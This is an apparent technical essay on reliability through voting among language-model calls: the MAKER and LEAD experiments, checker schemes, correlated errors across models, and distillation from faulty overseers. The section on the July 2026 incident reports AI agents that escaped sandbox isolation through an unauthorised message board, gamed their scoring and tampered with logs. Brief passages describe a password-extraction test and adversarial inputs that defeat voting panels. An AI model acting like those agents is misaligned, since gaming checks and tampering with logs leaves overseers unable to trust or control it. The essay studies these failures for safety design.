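In practice, an assessor knows neither number exactly, and doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the engineering was good, with p_A at 0.01% and p_B at 0.1%, or poor, with p_A at 1% and p_B at 10%. Multiplying the average p_A by the average p_B gives a failure probability of about 0.026%, but the correct figure is the average of the products, 0.05%. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough for a conservative bound that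 allows for such links.

An amplified group could serve as the complex channel, with a small conventional program checking its output. This would work well for mathematical proofs in a formal language, because a proof checker can be short enough for people to verify. The design also needs a safe action that the simple channel can take alone. It can shut down a reactor or reject a proof, but blocking all traffic on a hospital's network could itself cause harm. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to cases where the simple channel intervenes unnecessarily.

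A simple program could confirm that a transit plan stays within budget and serves every district. It could not tell whether the plan is good, so it protects only against failures that someone has specified in advance. Another copy of the model might judge more of the plan, but it could not serve as the simple channel, because nobody knows how to show that a neural network might be free of faults.

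## Experiments that vote on every step of a long task

A system can hold a vote on every step of a long task by asking a language model the same question many times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that used this method to complete more than a million dependent steps without a mistake.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier research had found that leading reasoning models, asked to write out the whole solution, usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

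MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. Each call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The call returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

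Starting fresh at each step keeps confused reasoning from spreading to later steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested a model on tracking a changing state within a single chain of reasoning, and found errors on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error.

### How far ahead the right answer has to be

Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because all the wrong votes go to one answer.

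Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes produces a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, and the ratio is always the same. The right answer therefore wins with probability

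1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A task of s steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. When failures are rare, the chance that at least one vote goes wrong is about s·((1 − p)/p)^k. Keeping that chance below δ requires a lead of about

k = ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up. The lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

If each call is right with probability p = 99.9%, (1 − p)/p is about 0.001. With a lead of two, about one vote in a million goes wrong, and a million-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. With a lead of three, about one vote in a billion goes wrong, and the task succeeds 99.9% of the time. If calls are right only 90% of the time, the ratio is 1/9, and a 95% target requires a lead of eight, which gives a 98% chance of success. A lead of seven gives 81%.

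| Accuracy of one call | Lead for 1,000 steps | Lead for a million steps | Lead for a billion steps | Average votes per step for a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 59 | 210 |

All the leads in this table are for a 95% chance of success. The average number of votes is about k/(2p − 1), so calls that are barely better than a coin toss need many votes, as in the margin-based bound of Zhao and colleagues.

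The formula also explains why MAKER splits the task so finely. If one call makes m moves, it gets all of them right with probability p^m, and two calls that both make mistakes will rarely produce the same sequence. The cost of voting therefore grows as 1/p^(m−1). At 90% accuracy per move, giving each call 100 moves would make the task about 25,000 times as expensive as giving each call one move.

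Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of moves and used these formulas to estimate each model's cost for the full task. Small models that do not reason at length before answering made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a required lead of three votes. Nearly all of the cost came from the first three votes on each step, because few steps needed more.

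### Steps that several calls got wrong

The formula assumes that every call on every step has the same independent chance of being wrong. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step was wrong in both runs.

This test could have missed a serious problem. With an error rate of about one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. If a quarter of those errors were shared, the test would still show no overlap about 6% of the time. With that much overlap, the full task would have about 260 steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, compared with about one if errors were independent.

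The full run had more of these double errors than it would have if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues expected at most one or two but found many more when they counted answers of up to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), especially when they used a program that repaired badly formatted answers.

MAKER avoids some of these errors by discarding answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of double errors, as you would expect if the model tends to fail on certain steps. In one long answer, the model treated a covered disk as free to move, found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated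 itself until it ran out of tokens. Discarding such an answer turns a wrong vote into a missing one, which does less damage, just as an error-correcting code can repair more missing symbols than wrong ones.

The program that read the answers also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. This rule checks the content of the answer as well as its format, and it relies on knowing what a valid position looks like.

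One step, number 10,241, needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one, and then put disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was disk 2. Taking 18 rounds to reach a lead of three requires at least eight wrong votes. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this should practically never happen, even in a million steps, so the error rate on this step must have been hundreds of times higher.

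The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew extra samples. The rule that votes must match exactly may have helped. Two groups of wrong answers made the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so their votes were counted separately. If the model had misread that one position more often than not, voting would probably have chosen the wrong move and ruined the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each call so that one unlucky phrasing does not affect every vote.

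### What the researchers had to supply

MAKER succeeded under conditions that suit voting unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for solving the puzzle and defined the steps in advance. Every step had one right answer, and an ordinary program could count identical answers without error. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a long procedure reliably. They distinguish this from insight, which includes devising the procedure.

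Iterated amplification needs both, because someone or something must decide how to split each question. A preliminary experiment with MAKER came closer to this. GPT-4.1 mini had to multiply two large numbers by repeatedly splitting the problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining their answers. Some calls proposed ways to split the problem, others voted on the proposals, and further calls solved the pieces and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is good evidence that models can vote on how to split a problem as well as on its answer, but multiplication has an agreed definition and results that anyone can check.

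### When a step is wrong most of the time

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested voting on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which some steps can be much harder than others. A row of cells holds n red pieces on one side and n blue pieces on the other, with an empty cell between them. The pieces slide or jump forward until the colours have swapped places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As with MAKER, the model received the strategy and made one move per call.

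On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step, which supports the claim that the puzzle suits voting. On Checkers Jumping, it was nearly always right on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces per side it was wrong more than half the time on a few. A majority vote makes errors on those steps more likely, as in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of uneven difficulty. A call that sees only the current position also cannot detect an earlier mistake, so a single wrong vote makes the whole run fail. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

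Their method, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), first asks several separate calls for the next move. If they all agree, it accepts the answer. If they disagree, LEAD takes the following steps:

1. It asks for the next eight moves from the current position, and separately for eight moves from the position before it.
2. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, and asks again.
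3. It takes the move that each remaining sequence gives for the current step and counts it as a vote.
4. It repeats this until one answer is three votes ahead.

The benefit comes mainly from combining different starting points. With 15 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. LEAD gives its voters different histories, much as von Neumann's scrambled wiring did.

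These are the shares of runs that o4-mini completed without error:

| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per step | Voting on each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

When Pushkin and Abbé used only sequences that began at the current position, the success rates fell to 96%, 4% and 0%. With 13 pieces per side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. LEAD also did worse than ordinary voting when tested with another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and 14 pieces per side, solving 84% of the puzzles while ordinary voting solved all of them.

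LEAD's main weakness is that it examines a step further only when the first calls disagree. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a hard step 5% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Seventeen calls would then all agree on the wrong answer 42% of the time, and LEAD would accept it. With 70 calls, that falls to 3%. Pushkin and Abbé had this problem on the longest puzzles they gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen, and had to raise the number of first calls to 70. If copies of a model always make the same mistake, LEAD cannot detect it, however many calls it makes.

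Pushkin and Abbé present their results as a limitation of MAKER, but they tested voting without MAKER's rules for discarding answers. On two of its hardest steps, o4-mini mostly erred by dropping one red piece from a long row of identical pieces, which left the board too short. A program that counted the pieces would have caught this. They suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent the mistake, but they did not try it. So the experiment is strong evidence against relying on votes alone, but it doesn't show that MAKER as a whole would have failed. That difference matters only for tasks where someone can write a check like the piece count.

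### How much each call should know

LEAD gives each call more to do than MAKER does, and other experiments also suggest that the smallest possible step isn't always best. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the reliability lost as a single long conversation fills up with the information lost each time work is passed to a fresh call.

They measured both effects on a bookkeeping task in which each step depends on earlier ones. From these measurements they predicted that a chain of fresh calls, each handling five steps, would outperform one long conversation on tasks of more than about ten steps. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. They did not test tasks short enough to show where the advantage begins. In their model, failures that all the calls share also limit how much voting can help.

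Voting also protects only the parts of a system whose outputs are voted on. In Pai and Xian (2026), *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b computed MD5, a function that scrambles a message into a 128-bit code, through 196 dependent steps. One copy of the model, the driver, kept track of four numbers throughout. Other copies did the arithmetic for each step, with a vote among three answers.

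The vote removed most arithmetic slips, but it didn't cover the driver's work, and most of the remaining failures came from the driver passing on a wrong number. Even when ordinary software did the arithmetic, only 21 of the 34 final codes from runs on one provider's servers were correct, and another 71 runs produced no final code. These counts are provisional and include abandoned development runs. In seven of the longer runs, the driver skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, a mistake that several copies of the driver might well have shared. MAKER avoids part of this problem because its calls vote on the resulting position as well as the move.

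### One generator and several checkers

Counting identical answers does not work when a question has many good answers. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes that one model call, the generator, write an answer and n checkers each approve or reject it. If at least k approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the generator writes a new one.

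Let b be the share of the generator's answers that are bad, and suppose each checker approves a good answer with probability a_g and a bad one with probability a_b. If the checkers decide independently, a good answer passes with probability

P_g = Σ C(n, i) · a_g^i · (1 − a_g)^(n−i), summed over i from k to n,

and P_b is the same with a_b in place of a_g. The share of released answers that are bad is then

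b·P_b / (b·P_b + (1 − b)·P_g).

This can work even when most answers are bad, unlike a vote for the most common answer. In the first test, GPT-4o mini solved a maths problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer 62 times out of 100, so a majority vote would usually have been wrong too. Other copies of GPT-4o mini then checked the final answer, approving 73% of good answers and 21% of bad ones. These checkers saw only the problem and the answer, so they could not be swayed by the user's objection, as the generator could.

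In the second test, a customer-service bot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. It leaked the password in 11 of 50 attempts. Its checkers did see the user's message.

With six checkers, Watts and Sokol collected 1,000 approved answers in each test:

| Test | Bad answers without checkers | Simple prediction | Prediction allowing for uneven approval | Measured |
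|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths under pressure | 62% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Keeping a password | 22% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

The paper reports requiring four approvals, but its simple predictions match its formula only if three were enough. With four, the formula gives about 3.7% and 0.4%.

Some bad answers are more convincing than others, and those are the ones that get through. The simple prediction ignores this because the formula above treats all bad answers as equally easy to spot. Watts and Sokol's second method accounts for it by estimating a separate approval rate for each answer in a sample. The gap between the two predictions becomes large when they are extrapolated. For the password task, the simple method predicts that reaching one bad answer in a trillion would take 41 times the resources of an unchecked answer, while the second method predicts 160 times. Neither figure is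 very reliable, since both come from 50 sampled answers, only 11 of which were bad. A convincing bad answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts would probably not be in the sample.

Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially with the resources used, provided that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. Even rare bad answers can break this condition. If one in 100 bad answers in the maths test were so persuasive that 90% of checkers approved it, any threshold low enough to let through good answers, which have a 73% approval rate, would let these through too. Enough checkers would filter out every other bad answer, but about 1.6% of released answers would still be bad. Raising the threshold above 73% would make this worse, because it would filter out the good answers first. Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can fully guarantee their condition when the number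 of possible answers is enormous.

The scheme suits transit plans better than MAKER's voting does, because two good plans need not match. But it relies on the checkers being more likely to reject a flawed plan than a sound one.

### Voting on judgements and plans

Repeated sampling helps much less when a model's judgement is consistently wrong. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual voters would vote. Anthropic's Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84% to 90%. For the group of voters the models represented worst, five runs did no better than one.

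Open-ended tasks also tend to fail on matters that MAKER's designers settled in advance. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of them on multi-step, research-style questions. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run and was usually a bad decision or an invented fact. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

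Wang and colleagues judged that going back to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Voting on each later step would not have helped in those runs either, because the voters would have been choosing the best way to carry out a bad plan. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did the annotation, and a sample of failures cannot show how often such systems fail.

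## Measurements of shared and coordinated failures among models

MAKER's extra double errors suggested that copies of one model tend to fail on the same steps. Other researchers have measured this overlap directly, but their numbers are hard to compare because some sampled one model many times, while others put the same questions to different models. Some also counted a shared error whenever two models were both wrong, and others only when both gave the same wrong answer. For a threshold theorem, the most useful comparison is between a vote's actual failure rate and the rate expected if the voters erred independently.

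### Many samples of one model

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) had coding agents try to repair 55 real software faults. They ran two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, 15 times each on every task, with three variants of the feedback between attempts. A run succeeded if the repaired program passed at least 60% of the task's tests, and a majority vote failed if most of the runs failed. The average Sonnet run failed on 14.7% of tasks, and the vote failed on 14.5%. If the runs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.05%.

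The average Haiku run failed on 56.5% of tasks, and the majority vote failed on 54.5%. If the runs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 70%, because a majority vote amplifies whatever the voters usually do, and these runs usually failed. On some tasks, all 30 runs of both models failed.

Repeated sampling removes only the random part of an error. Suppose a tunnel will cost $400 million, and a model that estimates the cost many times gives figures scattered around $250 million. Each estimate then has a fixed error of $150 million, which comes from what the model has learned, and a random error, which comes from sampling. If b is the fixed error and σ² is the variance of the random one, the average of N independent samples has an expected squared error of

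b² + σ²/N.

More samples shrink the second term but not the first, so the average approaches $250 million. A vote among a few possible answers similarly converges on the model's most common answer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested both predictions on 13 fairly small open models, with up to 30 samples per question. On rough numerical estimation problems, the fixed error made up about 87% of the squared error, so even unlimited averaging could remove only the other 13%. A single estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth 31.6% of the time, and averaging 30 estimates raised this only to 33.4%. At least one of the 30 estimates was that close on 57.3% of the questions.

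School maths problems gave a similar result. A single sample was right 34.3% of the time and a vote among five samples was right 34.1% of the time, although at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems. The scores were low partly because the models had to give an answer before explaining it. When they could see earlier answers and try again twice, accuracy rose by 26.5 points with one other copy in the team and by 26.6 points with 29 other copies. The 28 additional copies added almost nothing, so most of the benefit probably came from the extra chance to think.

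The random part of a model's error is nearly independent between samples, as the theorems require. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts each model's average error on a question from its individual estimates. The remainders from two samples of the same model had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03. In these tests, the model's fixed error on each question caused nearly all the overlap between samples' errors. Eckhardt and Lee similarly assumed that programs fail independently on a given input.

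Samples can also share a cause that affects many questions at once. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that one model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups when answers were drawn independently, but found them when all the questions in one pass used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. In an amplified system, a standard set of instructions could likewise link errors across every step. Varying the instructions between calls, as Meyerson and colleagues suggested for MAKER, would at least stop one bad example from affecting the whole run.

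Repeated sampling does little to improve yes-or-no judgements either. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, finding planted mistakes in maths solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. They estimated correlations between hidden scores, as in the model that Turkmen and colleagues used. Between repeated samples from the same model, the average correlation was 0.84 and the median was 1.00. A vote among three samples reduced the average loss, a weighted measure of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, by only 0.001.

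### Different models

Using different models should help more, since each has its own fixed errors, but different models can also make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from 12 developers 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, whereas two models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. The 87% may overstate the agreement if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, since those would count as full agreement.

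A majority vote among the 15 models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but above the average model's 0.746. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a good choice for someone who did not know in advance which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is therefore too harsh.

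The following table compares these votes with what independent voters of the same average accuracy would achieve:

| Voters | Average error of one voter | Error of the vote | Error if voters were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 runs of Claude Sonnet, coding | 14.7% | 14.5% | 0.05% |
| 15 runs of Claude Haiku, coding | 56.5% | 54.5% | 70% |
| 15 different models, Colombian law | 25.4% | 15.7% | under 2% |

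Voting across different models removed more than a third of the average error, while voting across repeated runs of the same model removed almost none. But the mixed panel still failed at least eight times as often as independent voters would have.

Models' errors also partly overlap on other tasks. For pairs of openly available models from different families, Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between hidden scores. If each model were 80% accurate, a majority vote with that correlation would be wrong about 14% of the time, even with an unlimited number of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. The first five judges supplied 90% of that, and adding more similar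 judges could not have raised the total above 2.6.

Models' errors seem to overlap even more in forecasting, though the measurement is less convincing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some of this correlation would exist even if the models had nothing in common, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier studies used similar events and measured errors in the same way.

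### Whether better models err more alike

Iterated amplification is meant to produce a more capable model each round, so it matters whether more capable models share more errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which avoids counting models as similar because both are usually right. They found substantially more agreement among more accurate models. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also raise the concern that more capable models share more errors. Their similarity measure corrects for accuracy too, but it counts agreement on right answers and takes into account the probabilities that models assign to each option.

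The questions may explain part of this pattern. When two very accurate models both fail, the question is probably hard and may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Whatever the cause, the errors that remain after several rounds of amplification may be the ones that voting is least able to remove. The drop in each copy's error rate would then overstate the group's gain in reliability.

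The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same developer share more failures. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same developer or basic architecture. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families among 17 models that answer questions about images. But Li and Hai found no clear family effect after adjusting for ability and task, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* also reports no distinguishable difference. On questions about Colombian law, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

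These results may differ because models in the same "family" are more closely related in some studies than in others. Bugaud's largest family contained five versions of one model, three of which were retrained versions of the same size, while other studies compared separate releases from one developer. Even in Bugaud's results, the difference between families is small compared with what all the models share. Drawing the voters from several developers is worthwhile, but it does not make them independent.

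### Mistakes in the tests themselves

Models also appear to fail together when the answer key is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models were marked wrong on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions in a general knowledge and reasoning test. On one of these, all 37 chose the same option out of nine. Agreement of this kind turned out to come from a flaw in the test, so the models may have been right.

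Flaws in scoring programs and test questions are common enough to matter. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their first scoring program on 50 repairs that they knew to be correct, and it rejected 23 of them. They fixed the main causes before the experiment. Manrique and colleagues found an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)" and several other hard questions that referred to a document the models had not received. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possible errors, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Bad answer keys therefore inflate the overlap but do not explain most of it.

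The format of a test can also mislead researchers. Ali found that the strongest pattern among 24 models, beyond general skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the same letters when he rotated the options. It came mainly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a marginal pattern remained after he removed the effect of guessing. Researchers who count how often models choose the same wrong option should therefore reorder the options before concluding that the models share a misconception.

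An overseer who leaves an essential fact out of a sub-question would create the same kind of common-cause fault in an amplified system that a missing document creates in a test.

### Where diversity helped

A majority vote among different systems is sometimes more accurate than any of them alone. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three methods classified speakers at city council meetings as members of the public or not. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to that method. The majority vote was correct 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method.

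Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that a team of five different models of similar size made better numerical estimates than any of its members. On maths and knowledge questions, mixed teams beat their average member but not their best one. This fits the Colombian result, where accuracy ranged from 58% to 91% and an equal vote gave the weakest model as much influence as the strongest. Mixing models has limits even for estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, averaging across models shrank their fixed errors by a factor of between 1.0 and 1.65 on four data sets, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of about 2.8 to 3.9.

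Bugaud identified the questions that the best model answered correctly but the majority got wrong, which made up 2.5% of one benchmark. Giving each model family a single vote corrected about a quarter of these errors. It also caused new errors on easier questions, where weak families gained influence, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out on this benchmark.

A better method used a small program trained to score each candidate answer by how many models and model families supported it and how accurate those models usually were. On a second benchmark, this method answered 66.5% of questions correctly, compared with 64.3% for the best model and 64.0% for a vote weighted by accuracy. The program must be trained on questions with known answers, which may not exist for transit plans.

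Li and Hai instead adjusted how many approvals a panel needs. If approving a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, the panel should require more than a simple majority. Choosing that number from measured error rates and correlations reduced losses on new questions by 15.7% compared with majority voting. Most of the gain came from weighing the two kinds of mistake, and less than a fifth from modelling the correlations. Knowing that voters fail together helps a designer choose a rule but does not remove the shared errors.

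Majority voting can reject a correct minority answer because it counts answers without comparing the reasoning behind them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges the steps on which copies agree and finds the points where their reasoning splits. At each split, another model receives the shared reasoning and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. The researchers trained this model on examples with known answers so that it would not simply favour the more popular branch.

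When the majority of copies was wrong but at least one was right, the system recovered the right answer 65% of the time on a set of school maths problems and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems. A majority vote recovers none of these by definition. Across four ways of organising the copies, the system improved on voting by about three points on average, while an ordinary model acting as judge did no better than the vote. The copies were small models and the problems had checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to plans. It is still good evidence that a correction step should compare the copies' reasons where it can.

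### Inputs that mislead every copy

All these error rates are averages over a fixed list of questions. A fault that appears only under certain conditions has no meaningful average rate, because the rate depends on how often those conditions occur. Suppose a model misjudges a log entry whenever the entry contains one unusual phrase, and never otherwise. If one entry in a million contains the phrase, tests on ordinary logs give an error rate of one in a million. If an intruder who knows about the phrase puts it in every entry, the error rate is 100%.

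The only upper bound on ε that holds for every input to this model is 1, which is above every threshold. The designer could lower this bound by keeping the phrase out of the input, but only after discovering that the phrase causes the fault.

Earlier mistakes can also cause new ones. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on each problem in a fresh conversation and in one that already contains wrong answers. If the two were strongly correlated, testing on clean inputs would show which problems a model still solves reliably after errors. With two earlier errors, the rank correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only 0.13 (indistinguishable from zero) for GPT-4.1. For the small open model Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.30 with two errors to about zero with ten.

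These correlations show that a model can be reliable on a problem in a clean test and unreliable on the same problem later in a chain, but they do not show how far accuracy falls. MAKER's fresh calls avoid this loss of reliability unless the earlier call passes on a result that contains the mistake.

An input that corrupts every copy of one model often corrupts different models too. Research has repeatedly found that many adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, also work on models that their designers never tested. The success rate varies widely between pairs of models. Similar training data and methods are a plausible reason for these shared failures.

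Suppose three models decide by majority vote, and 10% of an attacker's inputs fool each one. If the models fail independently, 2.8% of the inputs fool a majority, compared with 10% if the same inputs fool all three. Using different models therefore helps, but an attacker who can try 1,000 inputs will find about 28 that win the vote even if the failures are independent, and can then use those repeatedly.

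### The July 2026 incident

Independence also requires that copies cannot influence one another. This condition failed in July 2026 among AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how the agents coordinated an attack over several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board.

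Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, reports in a summary with the same title (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents were in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them apart. Within four hours they found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

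Those 700 were about 58% of the agents. Byzantine agreement without signed messages works only if fewer than one third of the participants are faulty, and a simple majority vote only if fewer than half are, so neither would have protected a decision made by this group. The attempts to influence the scoring are just as relevant, because voters who can tamper with the count can defeat any voting rule.

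The numbers do not show how many agents would have attacked without the message board. The agents may have shared a tendency to cheat that each would have acted on alone, or the board may have spread ideas that only a few would have found on their own. Tests on isolated copies could reveal the shared tendency, but would miss any behaviour that needs contact between agents. A designer therefore has to test the isolation as well as the agents.

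One incident is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. The agents had also been assigned to hack, which may have made a joint attack much more likely than it would be among copies that answer questions about transit. But the incident does show that separate sandboxes do not guarantee that agents fail independently.

The copies in Christiano's correction step would, by design, talk to each other before they vote. A designer could make coordination harder by letting them exchange only final proposals, but the good agents would then have less information for judging which proposals are safe.

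## Experiments on learning from a faulty overseer

Distillation has no counterpart in the circuit theorems. It may copy an amplified group's mistakes into every member of the next group, but it can also remove them. The outcome depends mainly on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the new model can learn.

### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Suppose an overseer labels log entries as harmless or suspicious, and gives the wrong label at random 30% of the time. The training data contain many entries of each kind, and a model that treats similar entries alike will give the label that most of them have. That label is wrong 7.8% of the time with 11 similar entries, 2.6% with 21, and about 0.1% with 51. The model becomes far more accurate than the overseer because training on many similar examples works like taking a majority vote over copies.

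When there are more than two possible labels, the right one only has to be more common than any particular wrong one. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits from data with 20 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and the networks still got more than 90% of new digits right. A tenth of the random labels are right by chance, so among 21 images of a seven, about three are labelled "7" and about two have each of the other labels.

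Suppose the overseer always labels one kind of suspicious entry as harmless. Every example of that kind then has the same wrong label, so more data only make the model more certain of it. With two possible labels and enough data, a model that gives the most common label for each kind of input is always right on the kinds the overseer usually labels correctly and always wrong on those it usually mislabels.

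Majority voting has the same limit, but training makes it permanent. In the earlier example of uneven difficulty, copies fail 90% of the time on the hardest 1% of inputs. A model trained on their answers has about the same overall error rate, 1%, but fails on the hard inputs every time. The old copies sometimes disagreed on those inputs, which could have warned the overseer, but the new copies all give the same wrong answer, so even LEAD would accept it.

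For training to remove random mistakes, the model must also give its most likely answer. Standard training teaches a model how often each label occurs. If the model picks answers at random in those proportions, it is wrong as often as its teacher, 30% of the time. Choosing the most likely answer is easy for a yes-or-no question, but a transit plan can take so many forms that each one may be unlikely.

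### Amplification with injected errors

In the 2018 experiments, most of the early training labels were wrong. Christiano and colleagues started with a model that answered at random, so the program that split the questions received useless sub-answers. The program could still answer the simplest questions without help. The model learned those answers first, which made the labels for slightly harder questions more accurate, and so on.

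The early mistakes did not last because the system kept producing new labels. It used each question and answer about ten times in training and then discarded the pair, so a mistake could persist only if the current model and program kept producing it. The system also answered sub-questions with an average of the model's recent versions, which early tests suggested made training more stable.

However, the correction came from reliable outside information. The program always split questions correctly, and it received the right answer whenever it asked for a basic fact about the problem. The rule for moving on to larger problems was weaker, requiring the model to predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from the amplified system, not from an answer key, so a model with a consistently mistaken overseer could pass by learning the mistakes.

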